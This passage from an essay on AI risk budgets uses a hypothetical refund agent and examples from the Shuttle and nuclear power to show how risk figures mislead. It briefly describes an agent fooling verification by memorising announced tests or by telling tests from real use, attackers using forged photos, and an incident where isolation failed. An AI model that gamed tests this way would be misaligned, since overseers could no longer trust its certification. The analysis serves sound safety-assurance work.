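The shop needs much less. An outside auditor could spend a few days rechecking a random sample of refunds, looking for relabelled errors, and checking that the last restart met its written conditions. The auditor could also order a stop without warning, at a quiet hour, and time how long payments continue to go out.

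## Checking whether a risk budget hides danger

An auditor can confirm that the shop keeps to its budget without finding out whether the budget describes the danger correctly. Critics of numerical risk limits say that budgets often don't, and that a precise figure discourages people from looking further. The shop can answer most of these criticisms, but answering them is much harder for a developer whose system might cause an irreversible disaster.

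### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Suppose a report puts the yearly chance of a disaster at one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

If the analysis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the risk would then be 1 in 100, the total is

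0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or about 11 in a million. Ten of those eleven come from the chance of a mistake, so a more precise version of the original calculation would hardly help. Even if the report had called the disaster impossible, the total would still be 10 in a million.

The chance of error is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of biomedical research suggesting that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The mistake can be in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of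 the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Safety reports for particle colliders show how this affects very small risks. One analysis put the chance that a collider at Brookhaven, in New York, would create a substance able to consume the Earth at less than 2 in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far higher than the stated risk. The argument did contain a flaw, because it relied on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth, and nobody would be around to notice if they had. The collider ran for five years before two researchers spotted this. Their corrected estimate was even lower, but nobody knew the flaw was harmless when the collider was switched on.

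*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme example. A physicist who studied the safety of the Large Hadron Collider spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the argument behind that figure had only a one in a million chance of being flawed, and a flaw carried a one in a million chance of disaster, the total would be 10⁻¹², or 10²⁸ times the stated figure.

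If an estimate of a moderate risk is mistaken, the true risk could just as easily be lower as higher, but an estimate close to zero has almost no room to fall. Ord and colleagues also consider that their own argument may be wrong. Suppose their argument would raise an estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, but has a 90% chance of being mistaken. The average of the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is still about 100 times the original figure.

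The shop's limit for ordinary errors is 3 in 10,000. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its tests went badly wrong and the agent really fails on 2% of requests, the expected rate rises only to 3.2 in 10,000. If the chance is 5%, the rate rises to about 13 in 10,000, which is more than the whole budget. But the shop would soon find out, because at a 2% failure rate its 137 daily audits would find nearly three undeserved refunds. The shop can't correct its estimate this way for a disaster that is supposed to happen once in a million years.

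### The Space Shuttle estimates

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated why the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose one.

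Estimates for the main engines varied just as much. The manufacturer's engineers put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, and NASA's own engineers put it at 1 in 300. The NASA engineers' managers again said 1 in 100,000. Feynman used the engines' record, which showed about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, only three of them in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess implied a failure rate of about 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

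Managers also used technical language to make bad news sound reassuring. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets to a depth of one third of its radius. Tests suggested that a seal would fail only if the erosion went three times as deep, so officials spoke of a "safety factor of three". But the design allowed for no erosion. Feynman compared the seal to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, which means the design has failed even though the bridge is still standing.

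Engine certification had the problem of moved limits described in the previous section. NASA originally required sample engines to run without failure for twice the time it wanted to certify. For some turbine blades, it later accepted a limit equal to the running time at which inspectors had already found cracks. Eventually people argued that only a broken blade should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

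Nobody seems to have calculated the Shuttle's risk figure of 1 in 100,000, although the Shuttle is often cited as a warning against such figures. NASA's documents said that it relied on engineering judgement instead of numerical probabilities. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* traces part of this attitude to the Apollo programme, when a study for NASA put the chance of landing someone on the Moon and bringing them home at less than 5%. Apollo then succeeded on six of seven attempts, so the estimate was far too low, but without such studies NASA's managers could believe what they liked about the risk.

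A proper analysis would have been more accurate, though still too optimistic. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) used later knowledge to estimate the real risk before *Challenger*'s last flight. They found it was about five times what a detailed analysis at the time would have predicted, mainly because analysts did not yet appreciate the causes of the *Challenger* accident and the loss of *Columbia* in 2003. Over the whole programme, two of 135 missions ended in disaster, or about 1 in 68, close to the engineers' estimate.

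### What engineers cannot know

*The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) gives a more general reason to distrust very low risk figures. To predict from tests how often a machine will fail, engineers have to know that the tests resemble real use in every way that matters. Any number of differences could matter, and no test can show that the engineers have considered them all. This is seldom a problem in ordinary engineering, where a rough estimate is good enough. But to claim that a machine will fail only once in a billion hours, engineers must be almost certain that the tests match real use in all these ways.

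Airliners' safety records match the calculations, which seems to contradict this argument, but Downer says this is because the industry really relies on service experience. Manufacturers change their designs slowly and build many nearly identical aircraft, so they know a great deal about how a new one will behave. Reactors are too few and too varied for that. According to The Ecologist's *Fukushima and the institutional invisibility of nuclear disaster* (2014), a French manufacturer told a British regulator that its new reactor would suffer core damage about once in 1.6 million years, while the historical rate of serious meltdowns was about one in 3,000 reactor-years. The new design may well be much safer than the old ones. But even with 400 such reactors running, the expected wait for the first accident would be 4,000 years, which is too long to check the figure by experience.

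A figure like this can also discourage people from preparing for an accident. *Disowning Fukushima* (Downer, 2013) describes how regulators came to separate "credible" accidents from "hypothetical" ones that they thought too unlikely to plan for. When the Fukushima plant lost power in 2011, its operators had to borrow torches from nearby homes to read the gauges. Their radiation meters could not display high enough readings, and the emergency plans did not mention cooling the reactors with seawater. An accident still needs a response plan even when its risk fits within the budget.

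The refund agent makes a million decisions a year, which gives it some of the advantages of an airliner. But when the vendor replaces its model, it is as if an airline had changed every aircraft overnight. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, adds that failure rates suit hardware, whose parts wear out at random, better than software, whose failures have systematic causes in its design. Applying hardware methods to AI can therefore give a false sense of safety. The shop can partly answer this objection by measuring a failure rate for a stated mix of requests, which is meaningful because the requests vary at random even if the agent's mistakes don't. That rate stops being meaningful once a gang finds a forged photograph that always fools the agent and sends nothing else.

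Benjamin and colleagues suggest allowing for the unknown by adding a margin to the calculated risk. They compared predictions with what happened later. A study in 1975 had predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, but the world's reactors had three in about 15,000, which is four times the predicted rate. The rate in the early years was about ten times the prediction. Their guidelines amount to multiplying the calculated risk as follows:

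| Kind of system | Multiply by |
|---|---|
| At least 125 real uses, and the risk has levelled off | 1 |
| New, but with familiar technology, little time pressure and safety put first | 2 |
| New technology, significant time pressure, and cost or schedule at least as important as safety | 5 |
| New technology pushed well beyond experience, under extreme time pressure | up to 10 |

Most of the data come from spaceflight, and nobody knows the right multiplier for AI, though the descriptions in the lower two rows sound much like frontier AI development. The method also assumes that the original analysis was competent. Multiplying the Shuttle managers' risk estimate by ten would still have left it about 150 times too low.

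### Looking for reassurance

The engineer Nancy Leveson, who studies accidents at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and explain away the rest. In a well-known example, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that many people who worked on the Nimrod's safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because Nimrods had been flying for more than 30 years. Leveson proposed that analysts try instead to show that a system is unsafe.

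The shop's engineers could make the same mistake without any dishonesty. Suppose they try 20 versions of the agent, all exactly at the limit, and test each on 10,000 new requests. Each has a 5% chance of a clean result, so there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. If the safety case mentions only that version, the evidence will look far stronger than it is. Outsiders often lack the information to notice such problems in AI research. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

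A written safety argument is easier to criticise, but someone needs a reason to look for its flaws. Ord and colleagues recommend that one team assess the risk objectively while another tries to demonstrate a danger, and that the two then repeatedly criticise each other's work. The shop could pay its second team for every undeserved refund it gets out of the agent. The shop should also publish how many versions it tested and what went wrong with the ones it didn't deploy. If a safety case reports no unfavourable evidence, it is more likely that nobody looked for any than that the system has no faults.

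### Harms outside the budget

The shop's budget leaves out wrongful refusals, so an agent that refused every request would meet it. Khlaaf argues more generally that safety is about harm to others, including harm from a system that does exactly what its owner intended.

Maynard (2026), in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, studies how harms drop out of AI companies' safety frameworks. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk, including persuasion, the use of models to change people's beliefs. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion, which did not fit the framework's new threshold for severe harm, and said it would deal with it through usage policies and investigations of misuse. In May 2026 a similar category, harmful manipulation, appeared in the separate framework that OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European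 rules. Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown in between, but regulators had gained a say in which risks were listed.

Maynard identifies four filters in the documents of four companies that determine which risks remain under consideration: whether a company can measure the risk, how severe it is, whether anyone can audit it, and how much managing it would disadvantage the company against its competitors. The shop's budget shows the same bias. Undeserved refunds are easy to count in dollars and appear in the accounts, but honest customers who give up after a refusal leave no such record, and finding them costs money that rival shops may not spend.

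OpenAI can reasonably defend leaving persuasion out of its framework, because tracking every possible harm would be unmanageable and a company can handle lesser harms by other means. But its usage policies set no published threshold for persuasion and didn't commit it to any particular response, so outsiders had little to hold it to. A developer can fairly leave a harm out of a risk budget if it discloses the omission and names the document that covers the harm. Otherwise readers may take a low total to mean that the system is safe in general.

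### Who pays when the budget is wrong

Companies also have financial reasons not to look for some harms. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model an economy in which computing keeps making automation cheaper, while checking the work still takes scarce human time. AI agents can then do a growing amount of work that people don't have time to check. If a company keeps the gains from unchecked work while others bear much of the risk, deploying that work is rational for the company even when it is bad for society as a whole.

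Suppose an agent saves the shop $5 million a year in wages but does customers $8 million of harm by leaking their personal details. If the shop has to pay only $1 million of that in compensation, it gains $4 million from using the agent, even though the agent does $3 million more harm than good. A check that prevented all the leaks would cost $2 million but save the shop only $1 million, so the shop has no financial reason to buy it. If the shop had to pay for all the harm, it would buy the check and still come out $3 million ahead.

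Catalini and colleagues therefore want liability rules that make companies pay for such risks. These rules would work well for leaks if customers could prove which company had leaked their details, but they would work badly for a catastrophe that no company could pay for and whose victims never consented to the risk.

The paper presents a theoretical model and doesn't measure how much unverified AI companies deploy. Firms also care about their reputations, and OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that companies don't always give in to commercial pressure. But the model raises a problem that good intentions won't solve. If AI takes over junior employees' work, fewer people gain the experience they need to check the AI's work later. The shop relies on its senior employees' verdicts, and in ten years few of its employees may have learned to judge a refund themselves.

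### A theorem about passing every test

Gumbau Mezquita proves that a bounded verification scheme can keep certifying a system that keeps breaking the rule it is supposed to follow. At each stage, such a scheme checks the system's behavior on a finite list of inputs, within a limited time, and bases its verdict only on that behavior. It is "faithful" if it certifies every system that behaves correctly on the whole list.

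The proof constructs a system that behaves correctly on every input on the list and wrongly on all others. There are infinitely many inputs, so some are always missing from the list. If the list changes at the next stage, the system changes to fit the new one. Every version therefore passes but still breaks the rule on the missing inputs. An agent could fool the shop in the same way if the shop always announced its test requests in advance and the agent memorised the right answers.

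The proof assumes that the supply of possible inputs is unlimited, the verifier sees only behaviour, the system's builder can know the tests beforehand, and one wrong answer anywhere breaks the rule. A claim that the agent fails on at most 3 in 10,000 requests doesn't meet the last assumption, because it permits some failures. Random testing removes the assumption that the builder can know the tests. If the shop draws 10,000 requests at random after the vendor has fixed the agent, an agent that fails more often than the limit has less than a 5% chance of passing every test, whatever its design, as long as it can't tell a test from real use.

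Gumbau Mezquita argues that certifying each new version with 99.9% confidence doesn't avoid the problem. But the cited result again assumes a list of tests fixed in advance, so it applies to a public benchmark that a model may have seen in training but not to random samples. Still, no random sample can support a claim about every input, such as that the agent will never send the order records to a stranger. Gumbau Mezquita also concedes that whether a real system ever behaves like the one in the proof is an empirical question.

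A simpler result in the same paper may matter more in practice. If a system switches to a new version before the checks are finished, that version runs uncertified until they are. In the four days the shop needs to collect 10,000 live requests, a new version as bad as the original agent would pay about 200 undeserved refunds, costing the shop $80,000. The shop can avoid this by keeping the old version running until the new one has passed.

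### Catastrophes that allow no second period

A yearly limit is the wrong kind of limit for an irreversible catastrophe, because no one could learn from it and do better the next year, as the shop can after exceeding its budget. A limit of 1 in 1,000 per year allows a total risk of nearly 5% over 50 years. If ten developers each ran that risk independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 years would be about 39%. The limit therefore has to cover the whole future and all developers together. One way to cap the risk over time is to shrink the permitted risk each year. If it starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves every year, the total for one developer never exceeds 2 in 1,000.

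Learning from experience also helps much less when the danger is human extinction, because a developer can't plan to learn from fatal accidents. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the Shuttle's risk hardly fell over its first 25 flights, and fell significantly only after NASA learned from events such as the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents where the main dangers were. The risk fell by almost a factor of ten over 30 years, but 14 astronauts died in that time.

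Without a record of failures, a developer has to rely on arguments, so argument error becomes a problem again. Ord and colleagues give the example of the Large Hadron Collider, where the feared disaster would have killed all 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the chance of disaster must be below 1,000 / 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety report has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it overly bold to assume so low a figure without a substantive argument for it.

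Independent arguments can reduce this problem. According to the collider's safety report, any black holes would evaporate at once, and if they didn't, similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each of two arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong and they share no common cause of error, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million. In OpenAI's September incident, for example, the monitoring worked even though the isolation had failed. Near misses like that one are also the best available evidence about disasters that haven't happened, provided companies report them.

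### The case for refusing

A developer knows it is within its risk budget only if it can show that the chance of an error in its safety argument, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe given an error, is below the agreed limit. Until somebody can show this, the cautious response is to refuse deployment or allow only uses that couldn't lead to the catastrophe.

Refusing to deploy a system can also do harm. If driverless cars cause 82% fewer injury crashes, as Waymo calculates, every year of delay leaves people injured in crashes that the cars would have avoided. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that doing nothing is one option among others. When people can't avoid a choice and have only rough probabilities, they have to use them for the harms of delay as well as the risks of going ahead.

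Delaying a technology usually does less harm than an extinction, which is permanent. Suppose waiting a year means losing one year of the technology's benefits, while a catastrophe would mean losing the equivalent of 1,000 years of them. Waiting is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. The argument is weakest in assuming that waiting lowers that chance at all. A year of safety research might, but a year in which one careful company stops and its rivals carry on might not.

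Critics worry that this reasoning would let anyone block anything by describing a big enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody needs to worry about dropping a pencil, because there is no plausible way for it to destroy the world, and *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. *Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that the objection has little to do with AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. I find this convincing only for dangers with a plausible mechanism.

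### Numbers that outsiders can attack

The best reason to state a risk as a number is that other people can show it is wrong. Feynman made the NASA managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 look absurd with one line of arithmetic. If they had merely called the Shuttle "acceptably safe", their claim would have been much harder to refute.

The history of nuclear power supports this argument only in part. The 1975 American study set out its methods and figures, so critics could examine them. Downer reports that in 1978 a review group sponsored by the nuclear regulator found that such studies understated their uncertainty, and that people were misusing them to judge whether reactors were acceptable. The regulator stopped treating the overall figure as reliable. Despite the criticism, it kept the general approach, and governments went on treating meltdowns as too unlikely to prepare for.

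But leaving the risk unstated would hardly have led to better preparation. The nuclear case is a reason to attach consequences to the number rather than leave it out. For example, a rule could require a plant to prepare for any accident whose estimated probability is based mainly on argument.

### A check for a published budget

Readers can test a published budget with six questions. Here are the shop's answers:

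| Question | The shop's answer |
|---|---|
| How low a failure rate can the tests support? | 3 in 10,000 for ordinary errors, from 10,000 clean cases, but no comparable figure for attacks |
| How bad would things be if the rest of the argument were wrong? | Attacks might succeed on 20 requests in 10,000 instead of 1 |
| Could a harmful system meet the limit? | Yes, one that refuses everybody |
| Who bears the harm, and who set the limit? | The shop bears undeserved refunds and customers bear wrongful refusals, but the directors set the only limit |
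| Who tried to prove the budget wrong, and what did they find? | Nobody yet, apart from testing the reviewers with planted claims |
| If the budget is wrong, how will anyone find out, and at what cost? | Random audits, usually within three months and for less than $100,000 if the rate doubles to 10 in 10,000 |

The shop can use the first two answers to make a rough calculation. If there is a 10% chance that it is wrong about attackers, the expected failure rate is 3 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20, or 5.9 in 10,000, and the expected loss is $236,000 a year. That exceeds its $200,000 budget even without an allowance for unforeseen causes. The shop could lower the monthly cap per customer, so that successful attacks cost less, or hand more cases to employees.

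If the tests can't support the stated rate at all, the reader should start from the developer's calculated risk, multiply it by two to ten for a new system, and add the chance of argument error. Even this is currently impossible for frontier models, because none of the 12 developers whose policies Stelling and colleagues scored combines a severity with a probability. A reader can still ask any developer the last four questions, which don't need a probability.
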